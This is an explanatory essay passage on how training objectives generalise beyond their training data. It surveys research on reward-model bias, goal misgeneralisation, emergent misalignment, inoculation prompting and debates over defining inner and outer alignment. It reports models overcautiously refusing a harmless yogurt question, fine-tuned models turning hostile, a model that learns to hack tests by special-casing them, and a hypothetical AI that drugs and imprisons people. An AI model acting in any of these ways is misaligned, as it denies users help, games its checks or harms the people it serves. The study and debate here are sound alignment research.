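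Some of a reward model's bias is present before it receives any human preferences, because developers build it from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The Llama models initially favored words about agency, such as individual achievement, while the Gemma models favored words about communion, or relations with others. The gap narrowed during training but never closed, and the rankings of both kinds of words stabilized about a third of the way through. More preference data reduced the bias. The comparison covered only two dimensions of value and two families of base model, so other biases could be weaker or more persistent.

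Developers could treat the reward model itself as the base objective, since the policy's updates use its scores. The objective would then be determinate for every text, as an objective written in code is. But it would depend partly on which language model the developers started from, and few of them would say they intended the differences that result from choosing Llama over Gemma.

### Reward models that agree in training

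In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test of how much freedom human preferences leave in a reward model. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained each copy as a reward model five times, with a different seed each time, which produced 25 reward models for each combination of size and task. The tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts, helpful answers in a dialogue, and whether a summary was consistent with its source.

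The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new examples from the training distribution. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4 percent on Reddit summaries (with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points), 69.2 percent on helpfulness (0.6) and 91.3 percent on consistency (0.5).

Eisenstein and colleagues then used the reward models to choose outputs. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes $n$ responses and the one the reward model scores highest is chosen. With 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time, at every model size, for both Reddit summaries and helpfulness. That figure may exaggerate the disagreement, since several responses could be nearly tied, and two models picking at random would differ about 94 percent of the time. However, reward models from other pretraining seeds also gave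 the winners significantly lower scores, and the gap remained in larger models. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more. Much of what each model added to the human labels therefore came from chance events before it was trained on them.

When a language model was trained on the scores from one of the reward models, the reward models' rankings of its summaries diverged as the summaries moved away from its original ones. The effect was stronger when the researchers did little to keep the model close to its starting point.

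One remedy is to average several reward models. At the largest size, summaries chosen using the average of five models with different pretraining seeds beat the original model's output 90 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 percent for five models with the same pretraining seed and 85.3 percent for a typical single model. But averaging can't correct errors that all the models share. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, yet after training on the averaged reward, roughly half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. So agreement among reward models doesn't establish that human labelers would agree with them.

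These reward models are small and old by current standards, and newer comparisons have different designs. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) measured disagreement on 300 prompts, with 45 pairs of responses for each. The reward model UltraRM-13B disagreed with a second model about 10 percent more than with a third. But different people's preferences went into these models, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the people rather than from how each model extends their judgments. We therefore can't use this comparison to determine whether the effect that Eisenstein and colleagues found with the data held fixed has shrunk.

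Two reward models can disagree about how to score responses to an ordinary question. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) trained language models to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, then scored their answers with reward models that weren't used in training. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, the language models refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The harmlessness reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, while the one not used in training scored them negatively. The difference in sign proves little by itself, because a reward model trained on comparisons can shift all its scores for a prompt by the same amount without changing their ranking. But the language models learned to refuse, which suggests that the original reward model scored refusals above answers.

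Whether the original reward model misjudged the refusals to discuss yogurt or correctly extended the labelers' verdicts depends, as with InstructGPT, on what the labelers were asked to judge. Nearly everyone would call such a refusal unhelpful, which makes the reward model look wrong. But a labeler asked only to pick the less harmful response might have preferred the refusal, since it can't contain harmful advice.

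## How the learner's inductive bias picks an extension

A trained model gives some output on every input it can receive. If engineers put the agent from the red-door mazes into a maze with a blue door, its behavior will fit some extensions of the old rewards better than others, unless it merely wanders. So training leads to an extension in practice, even if neither the reward code nor anyone's intentions determine one. When several functions fit the training data, the result depends on the learner's inductive bias, so the bias may also determine what the objective is.

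### One update with two codings

A very small learner shows how this happens. Suppose an agent sees one object at a time and decides whether to approach it. It receives two numbers, $x = (\text{door}, \text{red})$, each of which is 1 if the object has the property and 0 otherwise. The agent has a weight for each number, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, and approaches with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w \cdot x}},$$

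where the score $w \cdot x$ is $w_1$ times the first number plus $w_2$ times the second. The weights start at zero, so the agent approaches everything half the time. It then approaches a red door, $x = (1, 1)$, and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.2, the policy-gradient update is

$$\Delta w = 0.2 \times 1 \times (1 - p)\, x = 0.2 \times 0.5 \times (1, 1) = (0.1, 0.1).$$

A blue door, $(1, 0)$, and a red box, $(0, 1)$, now each have a score of 0.1. The agent approaches each with a probability of 52.5 percent.

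Suppose the programmer had coded redness as 2 instead of 1. The red door becomes $(1, 2)$ and the same reward changes the weights by $(0.1, 0.2)$. The blue door still scores 0.1, but the red box, which is now $(0, 2)$, scores 0.4. The agent approaches the red box with probability 59.9 percent and the blue door with probability 52.5 percent.

More training on red doors doesn't remove the difference. Every update is a multiple of $(1, 2)$, so the second weight stays twice the first. Once the agent approaches red doors 99 percent of the time, it approaches red boxes 97.5 percent of the time and blue doors only 71.5 percent. With the original coding, both figures would be 90.9 percent. The mazes, the rewards and the information in the agent's input are the same under both codings.

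Larger linear models have the same kind of bias. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a result by Zhang and colleagues about stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm for neural networks. In linear regression with at least as many features as examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the algorithm finds the set with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). For example, if a linear model has to give the red door $(1, 2)$ a value of 1, the smallest possible weights are $(0.2, 0.4)$, which give the red box a value of 0.8 and the blue door 0.2.

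### Color channels and random seeds

The way colors are encoded also seems to partly explain why Langosco and colleagues' agent, which had learned to find a yellow line, later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

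Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the original comparison favored the gem. The agent sees a shrunken image of the maze, and in a sample of 100 levels, shrinking made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20 percent of the time. They therefore used small mazes, in which both objects stayed visible, and drew the objects in pure colors.

In one experiment, 100 agents were trained to find a yellow line. Their training differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent was then tested on the same 1,000 levels. When choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Agents trained on the same task had therefore learned to extend it to new objects in different ways.

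Computer images consist of red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that relied mainly on the green channel went to the green line, and those that relied on the red channel went to the gem. To test this, they trained 100 more agents against plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Their choice between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation between agents in preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The apparent preference for color over shape was therefore partly an arbitrary preference for one channel.

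The color-channel explanation is incomplete, because agents trained to find a red line on a black background could use only the red channel, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An engineer who trains a single agent can't tell from its training score whether it is such an outlier. Real images rarely contain such pure colors, so the channel effect may be limited to toy problems, but the dependence on the random seed agrees with what D'Amour and colleagues found in much larger models.

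### What a network finds simple

*Simplicity bias* is a tendency toward simple functions. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), neural networks have it even before training, since a network with random weights is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes work by Mingard and colleagues in which a function's probability could fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. When they changed the settings of the random networks, the bias weakened and the networks generalized less well.

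A discussion post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, applies the idea to goals. It conjectures that in CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" takes fewer parameters to encode than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". Parameters that a goal doesn't use can take any value, so the simpler goal occupies a larger region of parameter space. With three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a plane and fixing two leaves a line, and a search is more likely to hit the plane. Nobody had tested the conjecture when the post appeared, and one commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more.

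Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measured when simplicity wins. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The learner has to pay once for describing a rule $p$, and then again for every example that the rule predicts less well than the best possible rule. With $N$ examples, the part of the cost that depends on the rule is

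$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule in bits and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example. Suppose a rule based on color takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. The color rule is cheaper up to 3,000 examples, and the shape rule is cheaper after that.

Marty and colleagues compared this theory with neural networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its color was also correlated with the answer. In some versions, so was a watermark at the edge of the image, drawn from a bank of arbitrary patterns. To find out which features a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. As the amount of data grew, networks switched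 from color to shape, and in the versions with informative watermarks they later switched from shape to watermark. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes for these switches had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden change, but the networks changed gradually.

This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity can predict which extension a network learns, at least in an artificial task with cleanly separated features. But Marty and colleagues measured simplicity using the networks themselves. They estimated $L(p)$ by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and recording how quickly the networks learned it. A simple rule here is one that this type of network learns from few examples, and the researchers note in a footnote that the length depends on the learning algorithm's prior knowledge.

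In their experiment, more data could eventually favor shape because color predicted the answer less well. In the red-door mazes, color and being a door predict the reward equally well, so $D(p)$ is zero for both. By this formula, the agent would learn the rule with the shorter description no matter how many red doors it visits.

### What language models learn from the same answers

Language models start with a different kind of bias, because they have already learned from pretraining on large amounts of text which kinds of behavior tend to go together. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave hostile or harmful responses in conversations unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. The effect was much weaker when the training examples contained the same kind of code but the user asked for it for teaching purposes.

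Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user implies malice, so training on such examples makes the model more malicious in general, whereas an educational request explains the code without malice, so training changes the model less. Their technique, *inoculation prompting*, applies this idea by adding an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training examples and removing it when the model is in use.

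In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on short math problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when it answered unrelated questions. When the training examples began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered unrelated questions in English, still often in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the trained model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. When they added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

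They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code and another contained *reward hacks*, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The third only expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. Control datasets, such as one expressing popular tastes, caused no emergent misalignment.

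In a further control on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, while a placebo with very similar wording but no mention of errors did not, so the content of the instruction matters. But some instructions about code brought the misalignment back at test time, and changing a single word of the inoculation, such as "malicious" to "evil", could weaken the effect. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't establish that the technique works in reinforcement learning.

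The added instruction is part of the input, so strictly speaking these models didn't learn different extensions of the same record. But neither the code nor the instruction assigns a value to answers to questions such as whether AI should rule over people. The models' behavior on those questions depended on what they had learned in pretraining about the sort of assistant that writes such code in those circumstances.

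Even data that seem unambiguous can have unwanted effects. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. They first told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it produced hacks 28 percent of the time. They then discarded every hack and checked the rest by hand, leaving 146 honest solutions.

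Finally, the researchers removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking and trained the model on these solutions. The model then hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same type than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, the hack rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. Training on these texts taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked to. Among other models trained on the same data, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking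 than keeping it.

This was a small experiment on one type of problem. The researchers didn't train a model on the programs alone, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. They note that, unlike in goal misgeneralization, the training problems weren't underspecified relative to the test problems. But the labels were perfect only for the final programs. The training loss also covered the reasoning, so "write honest programs" didn't fully describe what the model had to match.

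Later work has used the effect in the opposite direction. In *recontextualization*, Azarbal and colleagues generate answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior, then train the model on those answers under instructions more tolerant of it. Tan and colleagues report that this can reduce how much a model exploits flawed specifications in reinforcement learning.

### Keeping several hypotheses open

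If a learner's bias picks the wrong extension, engineers can try training several models that all fit the training data but differ elsewhere, and then choose among them. One method, by Teney and colleagues, penalizes models for relying on the same features. Another, called DivDis, trains one network with several outputs and penalizes the outputs for giving related predictions on new, unlabeled data. These data help because they include cases where the outputs can disagree, so photos of blue doors would be useful even without reward labels.

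Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, applied this approach to the game in which an agent had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Their algorithm, ACE, explored 50 levels with the coin somewhere else, without receiving rewards. It compared data from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about what earned the reward, reaching the right end of the level or getting the coin.

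A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two hypotheses. Alternatively, ACE could show a person one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and ask which was correct. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in the new levels, with the chosen hypothesis as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels and compared them with a simple program that always moved right.

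| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first program's high score shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. The standard agent scored 3.63 percentage points higher than that program, and the ACE agent with human help scored 16.20 points higher. The ACE agent also turned back for coins that the standard agent had passed, so it seems to have pursued them. But it still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so "solving" overstates the result. ACE is a proprietary algorithm, and the company that owns it ran the test.

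The person's choice is the step that matters most to the objective's meaning. The algorithm found two extensions of the training rewards, but the person decided which was right. The prudent agent avoided that decision because an agent in CoinRun can often pursue both goals. In a maze where the agent must choose between a blue door and a red box, the average of "reach a door" and "reach something red" would be one half for each object, the same tie as in the worked example.

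Another language model can take the person's place. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, using the maze in which an agent learns to go to the upper right corner because the cheese is always near it. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and 300 of the agent's runs. In 80 percent of their queries, GPT-4 identified that the training mazes did not distinguish the cheese from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. They tried several sizes for the region containing the cheese, and for seven of them, further training with this reward model in the original mazes improved the agent's performance in the new ones.

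A reward model that preferred cheese to corners didn't help when the region was so small that the two were indistinguishable in training, because the agent received the same rewards for pursuing either. Correctly identifying the intended extension is therefore not enough to make an agent learn it.

### Whether the objective is whatever the learner extrapolates

The learner always arrives at some extension, so one might say that this extension *is* what the training objective means in new situations. The objective's meaning would then always be determinate. Engineers could find the value it assigns to a blue door just by training the agent and seeing whether it goes there.

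The trouble is that the agent could then never be wrong. Let $S$ be the training record, $A(S)$ the extension that learner $A$ arrives at, and $O$ the training objective. If we define

$$O(x) = A(S)(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

then the agent agrees with its objective on every input, and misgeneralization is impossible by definition. Idealizing the human evaluator until her judgments matched the designers' intentions made every system outer aligned. Defining the objective by the learner's extrapolation does the same for inner alignment.

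The definition also gives the wrong result in cases where the answer is clear. The agent that ran past the coin would have been doing what its objective required, even though the code rewarded the coin. The worst of McCoy and colleagues' language models would have been right to infer "the lawyer visited the doctor" from "the doctor visited the lawyer". The objective would also change with details that nobody regards as part of it. Coding redness as 2 would make red boxes more valuable. Two agents that differed only in their random seed would have different objectives, and Marty and colleagues' networks would get a new objective whenever more data led them to switch features.

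Inductive bias is still just as useful for predicting what an agent will do. If a network learns colors more easily than shapes, we have good reason to expect its agent to go to the red box. This answers Goodman's puzzle for that agent, but knowing the network's bias helps explain the agent's errors as well as its successes.

Restricting the proposal to cases like the yellow gem, where neither the code nor anyone's intention seems to supply an answer, would avoid any conflict but add nothing. If the objective doesn't settle whether to go to the gem or the red line, an agent that goes to either one has not departed from the objective. We don't need to say that each agent was following its own correct version of the objective.

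### A reference learner or a simplicity prior

A better version of the proposal separates the standard from the agent, so that the agent can depart from it. Engineers could choose a *reference learner*, with a fixed architecture, coding and training procedure, and define the objective as what that learner would extrapolate from the same record, perhaps on average over many seeds. The one agent in 512 that strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line would then count as misgeneralizing, because the others didn't share its preference.

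This removes the circularity, but the reference learner can have the wrong bias too. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first experiment, most agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. If that majority were the standard, an agent that went to lines would be misaligned even if its designers had wanted lines. In CoinRun, if the reference learner were like the original agent, the objective would be to run to the wall, and any agent that went for the coin would be misaligned. Engineers would surely reject that learner in favor of one that values coins. But then they would be choosing the learner because it agrees with the code or with their own intentions, so the code or those intentions would be the real standard.

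A *simplicity prior* seems less arbitrary because it doesn't depend on any particular network. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, in which a program's prior probability falls exponentially with its length. The objective could then be the function computed by the shortest program that returns every reward in the record. If a program that detects red is 10 bits shorter than one that detects doors, and both fit the record, the first is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as probable.

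However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language could have a one-word command for recognizing doors. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the advice to prefer the simpler model has no determinate content until someone chooses a language or coding. Counting parameters instead doesn't solve this problem. The functions $\sin \alpha x$ have only one parameter, $\alpha$, but varying it is enough to match arbitrarily large sets of yes-or-no labels.

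Defenders of the prior can reply that switching between general-purpose languages changes a hypothesis's measured simplicity by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length lets a program in one language run in the other. The constant becomes negligible with enough data that distinguish the hypotheses, but the red-door mazes provide no such data. The programs for "red" and "door" may well differ in length by less than the constant, in which case the choice of language determines which is simpler.

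The coding still matters for neural networks, even though they may seem to provide a natural choice of language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small is already a strong prior for short programs, which would help explain why networks generalize. But in the worked example, the smallest weights that fit the data treat the blue door and the red box equally under one coding and favor the box by four to one under the other.

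It might still be reasonable to trust simplicity if simple functions reliably gave correct answers. Statistical learning theory has theorems that connect simplicity with good performance on new examples, but Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that these concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, roughly how limited the class is in the data it can fit. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of individual models. The theorems also assume that new examples come from the training distribution, so even a theorem about individual models would not cover blue doors if it made the same assumption.

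Simplicity has a more modest use as evidence of what people meant. Designers seldom intend a goal that switches from doors to gems in 2100, so an engineer guessing their intention should give that hypothesis little weight. Simplicity here means what people find simple, and a designer can overrule the guess by explaining what she wanted.

People could also agree on a simplicity prior or a reference learner, just as they agree on a scoring script for a programming contest. The objective would then have a value at the yellow gem, but they could just as well have agreed on a prior that favored the red line.

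## Definitions of alignment that presuppose an extension

Many definitions of alignment need the training objective to have values in situations that training left out, but don't specify where to get them. Reward code, human evaluators and trained networks can all supply these values, but they often disagree. Robust alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues defined it in 2019, is one example of such a definition, because it compares the mesa-objective with the base objective across distributions. By 2020, researchers were also applying the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" to models that don't perform search themselves. They tried to redefine the two terms, which led to a dispute about which situations an objective has to cover.

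### Optimal performance with infinite data

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) bases its definitions on how people would judge an agent's actions. An agent is *impact aligned* if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. It is *intent aligned* if the optimal policy for its behavioral objective is impact aligned, so an agent that appears to have the right aims can be intent aligned even if it makes a terrible mistake. An objective $r$ is *outer aligned* if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", is intent aligned. An objective of making as many paperclips as possible is not outer aligned, because more data would not make its optimal policy any more desirable.

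Hubinger uses the limit to exclude generalization errors. If a model performs optimally in every situation, none of its behavior is left to inductive bias, so any fault in that behavior must come from the objective.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wrote out a version of this definition for reinforcement learning. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right],$$

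where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the objective is outer aligned if $\pi^*$ is aligned with what people want. The result depends on which situations the expectation averages over. Wentworth took them to be the training situations. Hubinger replied that he had meant all the data, including whatever the model meets after training. In reinforcement learning, this means the actual *Markov decision process* the model is in, a formal description of an environment that gives its states, the available actions, the chances of moving between states and the reward for each move.

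Wentworth's reading doesn't require reward values outside training. *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* applies it to human evolution, treating natural selection as a training process that rewarded reproduction. Birth control pills didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so wanting them wouldn't have reduced our ancestors' fitness. A person who uses them could therefore have been optimal by the standard of ancestral fitness. Wentworth calls birth control an outer alignment failure because ancestral fitness turned out to be a poor proxy for fitness today. He calls masturbation an inner alignment failure because it was available all along and presumably wasted some effort, so perfect selection would have removed it.

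Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected that engineers can never include every dangerous situation in training, so on Wentworth's reading nearly every failure after deployment would be an outer alignment failure. Wentworth replied that training needn't match deployment exactly, as long as the system is robust to the differences that matter. But he also offered to treat robustness as a separate problem. Outer alignment would then mean that the reward function *would* give good policies a high reward if someone evaluated them in deployment. This version requires the reward function to have values outside the training distribution, which his first version did not.

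Ngo's own definition also presupposes an extension. He called bad behavior an outer alignment failure if the training reward function, "or a natural generalisation of it", would have rewarded the behavior highly. In the red-door mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" both look like natural generalizations, but only the second would reward an agent for going to a red ball.

### Whether more data can supply the values

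Hubinger explained that by perfect training and infinite data he meant optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters. Ngo pointed out that a model encounters only finitely many data points, so it could reach optimal loss by memorizing the answers. He suggested "could ever encounter" instead. Hubinger thought this was stronger than he needed and harder to define, because it relies on a counterfactual. He required only that the model give the best answer to every input it actually receives, including after training.

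Another commenter doubted that this answered the objection. A model that memorizes its answers always achieves perfect loss, but intuitively it doesn't seem intent aligned. If it isn't, no objective can be outer aligned, because the definition requires *every* optimal model to be intent aligned.

For supervised learning, Hubinger's reply seems adequate. If a memorized table has the right answer for every X-ray the hospital will ever use it on, its lack of answers for other X-rays harms nobody. In reinforcement learning, however, a policy is optimal only relative to other policies, which might have led to other states. A robot that keeps to dirt paths never touches lava, but its route is optimal only if a route across the lava would not have earned more reward. The reward function must therefore assign a value to lava even though the robot never receives it, which brings back the counterfactual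 Hubinger wanted to avoid.

Wentworth raised a different problem. A data set that includes both training and deployment situations has to mix them in some proportion, and since training maximizes an average, the optimal policy could change with that proportion. Training situations might make up 25 percent of the data or 98 percent, and the deployment share could even shrink toward zero as the data set grew. Hubinger replied that proportions don't matter in supervised learning, because a model with perfect loss has to be right on every data point, however rare.

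Wentworth answered that this is true only if identical inputs always have the same label. His example was MRI scans labeled for cancer. A scan doesn't contain enough information to determine with certainty whether the patient has cancer, so with infinite data the same image would appear with both labels.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of patients with a certain scan have cancer in the training population and 60 percent in the deployment population. If deployment supplies a share $w$ of the data, the proportion with cancer is

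$$0.3(1-w) + 0.6w = 0.3 + 0.3w.$$

If both kinds of error are equally bad, "cancer" is the better answer only when this exceeds one half, which happens when $w > 2/3$. So even infinite data from both populations don't determine the best answer until someone chooses $w$.

Hubinger said he wanted his definition to get rid of generalization issues. Wentworth replied that a good definition should separate them from other problems, not just work in cases where they never arise. Hubinger could avoid the dependence on $w$ by counting only deployment, as he proposed for reinforcement learning. But in the scan example, every patient has a diagnosis and every prediction has a loss, so the difficulty is how to combine existing values. If an objective has no value for an input, the problem is more basic, and no choice of $w$ can solve it.

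Rohin Shah, another participant in the dispute, used the lava grid world from the work on inverse reward design to show why outer alignment can't ignore the rewards assigned in new situations. Suppose the reward function gives +100 for lava, and the training maps contain none. If only the training distribution counts, this reward function is outer aligned because it encourages good behavior there. A robot that walks into lava whenever it can is also inner aligned, if that means behaving well according to the reward function. These two definitions together therefore fail to rule out a robot that walks into lava.

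A definition of outer alignment rules out this reward function only if it covers the +100. Shah pointed out that, under such a definition, anyone who claims that an objective is outer aligned has to consider every situation that could come up. He preferred to define outer alignment by what the reward encourages in training, and inner alignment by whether the trained policy behaves well in deployment. By his definitions, the robot in the lava fails at inner alignment because of what it does, regardless of the reward specified in the code.

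### Rewards that have no value for part of the world

Ngo also asked Hubinger what "the actual MDP" (Markov decision process) could mean, given that the world keeps changing. Hubinger answered that changes in the world can be treated as part of a more abstract state, so he was more concerned that the original reward function might not be well-defined over the whole world. In such cases, he wrote, "outer alignment starts breaking down as a concept."

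Suppose the only evidence of the objective in the red-door example is the list of ones and zeros, and the agent enters a maze with a blue door and a red ball. "Performs optimally on $r$" has no meaning in this maze until someone decides how to treat situations where $r$ is undefined. One option is to count every policy as optimal in those situations. An optimal policy can then do any harm that is possible there, so $r$ isn't outer aligned.

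Another option is to consider all the extensions at once. If $E(r)$ is the set of extensions of $r$, the requirement would be

$$\text{for every } F \in E(r), \text{ every policy that is optimal under } F \text{ is intent aligned.}$$

Requiring outer alignment under every extension is too strict for any objective with a serious gap. For almost any harmful act that has no value in the record, some extension assigns a reward large enough to make that act optimal. The remaining option is to choose one extension, but then whether the objective is outer aligned depends partly on that choice.

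People would also have to decide how much of the world the extension should cover. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* discusses whether the reward function or the training process is responsible for stopping an AI from kidnapping people. A generally capable AI could kidnap someone, so its reward function ought to cover kidnapping. If the AI has a narrow task, people feel that they shouldn't have to mention kidnapping and that the training process should prevent it. The essay proposes defining in advance how to divide responsibilities between the reward function and training. This is sensible, though it means that two teams could classify the same failure differently while agreeing about what happened.

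Several of Hubinger's other definitions also fail where the base objective is undefined. An agent is *robust* if it performs well on the base objective even off-distribution. It is *objective robust* if a policy that pursued its behavioral objective perfectly would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is *inner aligned* if the same is true of its mesa-objective. If the base objective is not defined for blue doors or red balls, none of these definitions determines whether an agent that chooses between them is robust or aligned.

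Impact alignment and intent alignment don't have this problem, because they are defined by people's judgments of the agent's actions rather than by the base objective. What people "would judge" still depends on a choice of counterfactual, as it did for the programmers on the farm. But under either definition, the farm can count as misaligned even if we haven't settled whether the programmers' reward covered it.

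Hubinger connects his definitions by arguing that if the base objective is outer aligned and the agent is objective robust, the agent is intent aligned. The base objective appears in both premises but not in the conclusion, so it serves only as a link between what people want and what the agent pursues. If the objective has no determinate meaning in some situations, engineers can't use this argument to establish that the agent will behave well in them. They can still ask whether it will and look for other evidence.

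### Goal misgeneralization and Soares's two AIs

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization from Langosco and colleagues also needs reward values in the new situation. It starts with an agent trained to maximize a reward

$$R(s, a, s'),$$

a number that depends on the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, and that exists for every valid combination of the three. Some aspect of the environment then changes, and with it the distribution of what the agent observes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent is as competent as before but now gets low reward, because its behavior seems aimed at some other reward function, $R'$. Langosco and colleagues call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioral objective. They contrast this with a failure of capabilities, for instance when a change of contrast corrupts the images that the agent sees.

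CoinRun satisfies the definition because the reward code still runs when the coin moves. But in a maze with a blue door and a red ball, an agent can get low reward only if the reward function assigns a value to whichever object the agent reached. Calling the objective "intended" also assumes that the reward function matches what the designers wanted, which holds for the coin reward but not for a reward of +100 for lava.

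One of the paper's authors later called the definition "flawed in many ways" in a comment on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For example, an agent's goal might concern things outside the environment's state space, so it wouldn't be the same kind of function as $R$. The author also found it "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution, but didn't know of a definition without similarly large flaws.

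Soares's essay compares two AIs that behave identically in training, where they tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen when they need someone to talk to. The first cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks each person in a separate, heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The second has a mixture of goals other than happiness, such as basic desires for energy and memory, which happened to produce kind behavior in training. In deployment, the balance among those goals shifts, and it spends most of the universe's resources on things that involve little happiness.

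Soares thinks the distinction matters because the two AIs need different solutions. Engineers have to make the first AI's concept match theirs even in extreme cases, whereas they have to get the second to care about one particular concept at all. He considers the term "misgeneralization" misleading for both, but more so for the second. In his analogy, primates that invented condoms weren't misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because no such concept had been guiding their choices.

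The author who commented on the definition classified the second AI as a case of goal misgeneralization but not the first. The author reasoned that if an agent is rewarded for making people happy and then does so with heroin, it "is doing fine on the training objective", so the fault is in the reward. This assumes that drugged prisoners count as happy. Another commenter tried to place the two AIs among the types of pseudo-alignment and found that whether the prisoners count as happy seemed to matter.

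The training record of jokes, flowers and conversations fits more than one extension of the objective. If the objective rewards pleasant feelings, the first AI gets a very high reward and the reward is misspecified. If it rewards the sort of happiness that people would endorse, the AI gets a low reward and has misgeneralized. The formal definition doesn't determine which extension is correct. The second AI is easier to classify because it scores badly on any plausible extension that rewards happiness, so the choice among them doesn't change the verdict.

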